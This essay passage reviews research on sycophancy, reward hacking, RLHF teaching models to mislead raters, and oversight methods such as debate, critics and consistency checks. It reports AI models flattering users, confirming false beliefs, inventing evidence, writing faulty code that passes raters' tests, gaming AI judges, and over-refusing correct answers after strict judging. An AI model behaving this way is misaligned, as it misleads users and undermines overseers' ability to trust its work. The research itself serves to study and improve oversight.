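When 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, saying it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated a flattering chatbot much higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. So people could distinguish comfort from information when researchers asked about each, but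 a single overall choice combined the two.

Longer use has been harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using the chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and the researchers link this to having less contact with people. But nearly two-thirds of the users dropped out, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to chatbots more.

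On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

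Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Users soon complained about the flattery, so many of them could recognize it. But the flattery was easier to see over dozens of replies, while a person clicking a rating button judges only one, and one warm reply is often welcome.

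Flattery can also be reduced. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical just by having it begin its answers with the words "wait a minute".

### Conversations that people may come to regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined how users of its own chatbot, Claude, rated conversations that might harm them. The researchers used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations, without reading users' private messages, for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to hand moral judgments to the AI, or lead them to act in ways that don't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, with instructions on when to send them, and users came back repeatedly for more.

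Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But such risks were more frequent when people asked about relationships or how to live, the subjects on which they most need wise advice.

Conversations that the system flagged as moderately or severely risky got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than others. This might mean that people enjoy the replies that weaken their judgment, or that people in distress are grateful for any help. The ratings come only from users who chose to rate, and the system flagged possible rather than actual harm because researchers rarely see what users do afterward.

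Some users returned after sending messages that Claude had written and told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Sharma and his colleagues found that ratings fell below the usual level when a conversation showed that the user had already acted on such advice or on the AI's moral judgments. Ratings stayed high among people who had taken on false beliefs and acted on them. The first group had seen how others responded to their messages, while the second interpreted events through their false beliefs, much like the people in Nguyen's echo chambers.

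The bias can also pass from people to AI models. Companies often train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. Sharma and his colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

### When do good ratings mean good results?

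The cases differ in how closely the ratings followed the results.

| Help | What people rated highly | What researchers compared it with | Did ratings follow results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculus course | Professors whose classes did well in the exam | Exam; later courses | Yes for the exam; no for later courses |
| Physics class | A fluent lecture | A test right after class | No, they ran opposite |
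| Medical class | Working on cases in teams | A test right after class | Yes, on average |
| Heart attack care | Hospitals with more satisfied patients | Deaths | Yes |
| Online consultation for a cough or cold | Getting an antibiotic | What antibiotics can treat | Often not |
| Chatbot on a quarrel | Taking the user's side | Willingness to make amends | No, if amends were due |
| Chatbot over three weeks | Flattery | Satisfaction with other people | No, by a small margin |

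Ratings matched results best when the raters had already experienced much of the result. Calculus students could tell whether their professor was preparing them for the exam, and hospital patients could tell whether anybody was looking after them. Better help got lower ratings when it included something unpleasant that worse help could leave out, such as hard problems, a doctor's refusal or being told one was in the wrong. People noticed the unpleasant part immediately but saw the benefit only later, if at all.

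Some of the advice the woman most needs, such as a letter telling her that her brother has reason to be angry with her, would therefore be at a disadvantage even if she could follow the argument perfectly. But researchers tend to study cases in which they already suspect that pleasing people and helping them conflict, so the number of mismatches in the table doesn't show how common they are. Ratings may be a much better guide to which of two advisers is wiser when both are equally kind and equally demanding, but none of these studies tested that.

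Asking people later helps only if they have learned something in the meantime. Claude's users learned from the replies to their messages. The people with the flattering chatbot felt more understood as the three weeks went on. In the British trial, people credited the chatbot with improvements that probably had other causes. Waiting may even make people more confident in a mistaken good opinion.

Outsiders have one clear advantage over the person getting the advice, because its flattery isn't aimed at them. Strangers on Reddit saw fault where the chatbots saw none, and OpenAI's testers had doubts that its users in the trial did not. But outsiders lose this advantage when they put themselves in the user's place. In two of Cheng's experiments, people only imagined that the quarrel was theirs, and they still preferred the reply that took their side. Companies that ask raters to adopt the user's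 position may therefore get the user's bias too. Outsiders also have their own weaknesses. Kumar's raters had no personal stake in the posts they read, but when they compared two edited versions of each Reddit comment, they preferred the one that was more than twice as long.

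## Ways to test AI judgment that exceeds the rater's

A company that doubts its raters could hire more of them and go with the majority, but this makes the result less accurate if each rater is wrong more than half the time. Suppose 25 people compare two letters of advice and their mistakes are unrelated. If each person picks the wiser letter 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If each picks it only 45% of the time, the majority will be right about 31% of the time. With 101 people, the figures are about 98% and 16%.

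Raters who do well on average can still usually be wrong on some kinds of question. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on four questions in five, but only 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the wiser letter there tends to sound cold. Their average is 60%. A majority vote of 25 such raters will be right about 79% of the time overall but almost never on that last fifth of the questions, so adding more raters cannot raise its accuracy above 80%. The panel will also look most certain on the questions it gets wrong, because about 80% of its members will agree on those, compared with about 70% on the others.

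Companies also use AI models as raters, and these can share blind spots too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and used AI judges to decide which answers to reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked those words, it gave the right capital 94% of the time. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

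A majority vote of five AI judges did almost as much damage, because judges from different companies tended to reject the same correct answers. One of the two models in the study also refused at least 62% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. If human ratings work the same way, raters who mark down a few letters advising patience could teach a chatbot to stop advising patience at all.

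### What training on ratings does to the answers

Ratings become less reliable when a company trains a model on them, because the model gets better at whatever convinces raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now long out of date. They trained the models to maximize an automated prediction of human approval, then had people judge answers from before and after training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, with a model's argument for one answer to read. In another, ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

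People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, raters' approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%, and their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of 25 such raters would be right about one time in five. The models had learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively, and to write faulty programs that still passed the raters' tests. Raters with more time might have caught more of this.

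In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on ratings makes a model more inclined to agree with mistaken users. In their simplified account, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's score under a model of the raters' preferences, and *β* is how strongly training favors high-scoring replies.

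Suppose a model endorses a mistaken plan in 30% of its replies before training, and every endorsing reply scores one point more than every reply that corrects the user. With *β* at 1, the odds of an endorsement rise from 3:7 to about 8:7, so the model endorses the plan 54% of the time. With *β* at 2, it does so 76% of the time. A mild preference among raters can thus lead the model to endorse mistaken plans in most of its replies. Training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorsed such plans beforehand. But even when corrections score better on average, a few endorsing replies with exceptionally high scores can make endorsements more common if the company trains hard enough.

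In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing replies often scored higher, and that this changed the models' behavior in every setup they considered. Their remedy subtracts just enough from the scores of agreeing replies to stop agreement from increasing. OpenAI could have used something like it on the GPT-4o update it withdrew. But the method is meant for beliefs known to be false, and nobody knows whether a chatbot that agrees with the woman about her father is making a mistake.

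Answer keys for a small share of the questions can also protect training from an AI judge's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to get its AI judge to answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, so its accuracy collapsed while its score kept rising. Supplying the correct answers for 10% of the questions, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. A company training a model to give advice could include questions about pension law, though this might not improve the model's judgment about what a pension is worth.

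### Critics and debates

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks the people could not do or judge unaided. One of the most studied is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Ideally, each debater will point out the other's errors, so the person has to judge only the points in dispute.

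The best early result came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). People answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read, while AI debaters had the text and could show verified quotations from it. The raters were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, and 88% after a debate. The single adviser argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single adviser more persuasive, since it also got better at arguing for wrong answers.

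These raters could understand the text but didn't have it, and a verified quotation can settle a dispute about a story just as a copy of the leave policy can settle a dispute about leave. A harder test is whether debate helps people who know little about a subject and may hold false beliefs about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

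| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with small groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing, and 65.3% is well below the 88% in the earlier study. Letting people discuss the debate in groups afterward did not improve accuracy further. The raters' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Those who put it at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the raters in the groups the researchers pooled for this analysis.

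It is unclear whether AI judges could replace human ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on disputed claims about COVID-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4, and that panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge that disagreed with all the others changed its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

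A single critic may provide most of the benefit of a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had strong AI models write programs or solve logic puzzles while weaker models judged the solutions. Adding an AI critic improved the judging in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. With only five pairings, these patterns are plausible as general rules but not established.

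People may also stop checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to give useful help to people who can see an AI system's answers and know the system is usually right. Such raters have good reason to accept most answers, so they get little practice at rejecting them.

Google DeepMind has tested whether debate also keeps a judge reliable during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3%.

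In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by capping objections at 150 words, which they admit also keeps a critic from making a subtle point.

All these experiments used questions with an answer key. With the letters about the father, a critic could expose wrong facts and missing options, but a debate over values might never reveal a demonstrable error. Researchers could still run a test closer to advice by copying a careful letter and adding one serious but hidden fault, such as a plan that depends on her brother's money without his agreement. They could then see whether a critic helps raters choose the original. The result would apply only to faults that somebody already knows how to plant.

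### Looking for contradictions

A person can sometimes prove that a superior adviser has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. The forecaster must put its chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

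Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. The researchers transformed 200,000 random positions this way and compared the engine's evaluations before and after, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

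People can test an AI whose judgment exceeds theirs by checking whether its answers contradict each other. An amateur who would lose every game against the chess engine Leela can see that two different evaluations of the same position cannot both be right. Few other methods let people find errors in judgment so far above their own. These checks also work where experts disagree about the answers. For example, Fluri and his colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

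Passing consistency tests proves much less than failing them. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested whether the probabilities given by 21 small decision-making models were consistent with each other. For example, the chances of "yes" to a question and "yes" to its opposite should add up to 100%. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A dummy program that ignored every question and spread its probabilities evenly scored 89.4, though its accuracy was no better than chance. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that two leading model families gave 60% of their wrong answers to financial questions with high consistency.

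Training that improves a model on one check can make it worse on another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast cut its violations of the probability rule for two events happening together by 75% on one measure, but made its forecasts of events and their opposites 46% more contradictory.

Moral advice can be tested the same way. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a method of asking models to apply one ethical theory to slightly different situations, turning the replies into logical statements and counting the contradictions. Someone testing a chatbot's advice on the father could describe the case first as the daughter and then as the brother, or first as someone leaning toward resigning and then as someone leaning toward staying. If the chatbot recommends whatever the writer already leans toward, it is probably flattering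 the writer.

The tester still has to decide which changes should not affect the advice. The woman's leaning is some evidence of what she values, so a wise adviser might reasonably consider it. And a chatbot that told everyone to keep their job would pass all these tests.

### Forecasts that come due

Forecasts can be checked against what happens. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and since always saying 50% scores 0.25, an average below that over many questions shows some skill. Forecasters can expect their best scores when they state their real beliefs, because exaggerating confidence raises the score more on the misses than it lowers it on the hits.

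An AI system is much easier to test than a friend because it can answer thousands of questions. Suppose one adviser gets 70% of yes-or-no forecasts right and another gets 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. After ten questions, the worse adviser will often be level or ahead. The better one will lead more than nine times in ten after 100 questions, and almost always after 1,000. Both must answer the same questions, or an adviser could get a better record by choosing easy ones. Raters of any skill level can understand the result, as Goldman said of eclipse predictions.

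In 2023 Fluri and his colleagues thought that language models were probably worse forecasters than people, but noted that measuring the newest models would require waiting for the predicted events. Models have improved a lot since then, and a model's record on resolved questions can show whether it forecasts better than the best humans without anyone having to follow its reasoning. Until the events happen, the consistency of a model's forecasts gives a partial indication of their accuracy. Feng cites earlier research that found AI forecasters' consistency was correlated with their accuracy once the results were known.

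Much of what the woman needs to know is a forecast, such as how long people with her father's symptoms usually go on walking, how often brothers who promise money for care still pay after two years, and how many carers who leave a city payroll job return to one. An AI system with an excellent record on questions like these would deserve more trust on them than either friend. Her hardest forecasts are conditional. She wants to know how things will go if she resigns and how they will go if she stays, but only one of those forecasts can ever be checked. Researchers can partly get around this by scoring forecasts for groups of carers who resigned and groups who stayed, although the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how they fare.

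A forecasting record says little about values. Two advisers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether she should go.

### Asking again after months

Researchers could also ask people to rate the advice after they have lived with it. The main difficulty is that this takes many people. Detecting the earlier gap of 10 percentage points between wise and mediocre advice takes about 390 people in each group. If a quarter of those who get the wise advice ignore it and do no better than the mediocre group, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points, and each group needs about 690 people. Many will also stop replying. If they drop out at the same rate as Character.AI's users did, the study would need to start with nearly 1,900 people in each group.

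A large AI company could easily find enough people to compare two versions of a chatbot. It could assign users to a version at random and ask both groups the same questions a year later. Because users wouldn't choose their version, self-selection couldn't explain a difference in results, but unequal dropout still might. If users were more likely to leave one version because its advice had gone badly, that version would look better than it was.

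The question's wording also matters, because "Was the advice good?" invites people to defend what they did. In the British trial, people credited a chatbot with improvements that a chat about hobbies also seemed to produce. It would be more informative to ask whether the person has gone into debt, gone back to work or stopped speaking to a brother, since the answers don't depend on gratitude. But these outcomes miss a lot of what makes a life go well, and a company that trained its chatbot on them would reward cautious advice about money over everything else.

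Delayed ratings also have a practical problem, because companies replace their models every few months and a rating will usually arrive after the model has been withdrawn. They may be most useful for showing which kinds of immediate rating to trust. If, a year later, people regret giving a thumbs-up to reassuring replies much more often than they regret giving one to critical replies, the company can give less weight to praise for reassurance when it evaluates later models.

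### Teaching the rater

The methods so far leave raters as they are, but people can also learn from the advice they judge. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked students to estimate distances between European capitals. After ten estimates on their own, most students gave a first answer to each question and then saw an earlier participant's estimate. The researchers wanted to know whether the students' first answers would improve on later questions.

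Students who estimated distances and got advice from a different person each time cut the average error of their first answers from 66% of the true distance to 46%. Students with no adviser didn't improve. About 83% of the benefit of having an adviser came from these better first answers, and 17% came from adjusting an answer after seeing the advice. The researchers think students noticed, for example, that their guesses were usually longer than other people's, and shifted their sense of scale.

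In a second experiment, students estimated the weights of household objects such as hammers and umbrellas. Their average error was 84% with the best adviser from a trial group, 120% with a middling adviser, 235% with the worst, and 199% with no adviser. The difference between the worst adviser and none could be due to chance, so bad advice didn't clearly make estimates worse. Students were told their adviser's rank, but they still failed to see that the best adviser was much more accurate than the middling one.

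In a third experiment, also on distances, some students got no information about their adviser's accuracy. They could tell good advisers from bad only slightly, estimating the best adviser's average error at 37% and the worst's at 49%, when the true figures were 22% and 146%. Yet students with the best adviser improved about as much as students who had been told how good he was, and students with the worst did not get worse. Schultze and his colleagues suggest that people can reject an absurd figure, such as 30,000 kilometers from London to Rome, even if they can't say whether 1,500 or 2,000 is nearer the truth.

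A rater's range can therefore grow, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts also showed at a much higher level. But distances have known answers, so the researchers could see that the students were learning and not just coming to agree with their advisers. On questions of value, a rater who spent a month reading an AI system's letters and came to prefer its judgment might have become wiser, or might have been persuaded without becoming wiser, and ratings alone can't show which. A company could test its raters on problems with known answers before and after, but that would show only that they hadn't become worse at those problems. Letting the system under test teach its raters would also be unwise, because they would pick up its blind spots.

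### Five people and Claude disagree

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample, a case the definition gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had AI models do this for 20 concepts, including friend, sandwich and lying. A model offered a counterexample to a proposed definition, another copy of the model repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. The two researchers, one of them a philosopher, and three graduate students in philosophy then judged whether each of 60 counterexamples worked. All 60 were by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

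On average, the people accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60% of the same set. Individual people disagreed with Opus in 108 of 300 verdicts, and in 96 of these the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. The people also disagreed with one another. Pairs of human raters scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Opus agreed with each person about as much as the people agreed with one another.

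Everyone accepted a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it as a counterexample to the definition of a game as something done for fun. They also agreed that a family two miles away doesn't refute the definition of a neighbor as someone in close proximity, because two miles can be close in the country. But when Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, four of the five people said it wasn't a game at all.

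The people may be right that Opus is too lenient, particularly since another copy of it wrote the counterexamples. Or Opus may be seeing sound but subtle objections that the people miss. The acceptance rates fit both explanations. If Opus accepts 95% of sound counterexamples and 40% of unsound ones, its 60% acceptance rate means that only about 36% of the set were sound, close to the 32% that the people accepted. If it accepts 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound, about 61% were sound, and the people would have to be missing about half of those.

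Researchers could help separate these explanations by mixing in counterexamples whose status nobody disputes. They could include sound ones that philosophers have agreed on for decades, write others that the definition plainly handles, and measure how often each rater errs. If Opus accepted 40% of the failed counterexamples, that would be strong evidence that it is too lenient. If the people rejected half of the sound ones, they would have to recheck their other rejections. But undisputed cases are usually easy, and a rater can get every easy case right and still miss the subtle ones.

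Asking for reasons might settle some of the remaining disagreements. Under one definition, accusing someone meant saying that they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three philosophers accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition covered the mother's remark, and the fifth pointed out that the definition had two possible meanings. If they had first chosen between those meanings, they might well have agreed. Opus defended make-believe partly by appealing to psychologists and ordinary usage. Researchers can check the claim about usage by asking a few thousand English speakers whether children playing house are playing a game.

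A survey comes close to an answer key, because what "game" means depends largely on how people use the word, and it can also be used to grade the definitions themselves. In a longer run with three other models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but by Opus's own marks they stopped becoming more accurate after the second round. Instead of relying on those marks, researchers could list cases on which nearly all speakers agree, such as chess, poker and brushing one's teeth, and count how many each definition classifies correctly. A counterexample would then count as useful if the revision it prompted classified more cases correctly. Philosophers who doubt that concepts like "game" have exact definitions, as Wittgenstein did, could still accept the count as a measure of which definition is better.

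In advice, such a list exists only for the worst letters, like the one telling the woman to resign tonight without asking her father. A survey of a few thousand people on the choice between her two friends' letters would show what most of them would do, but the majority could be wrong.
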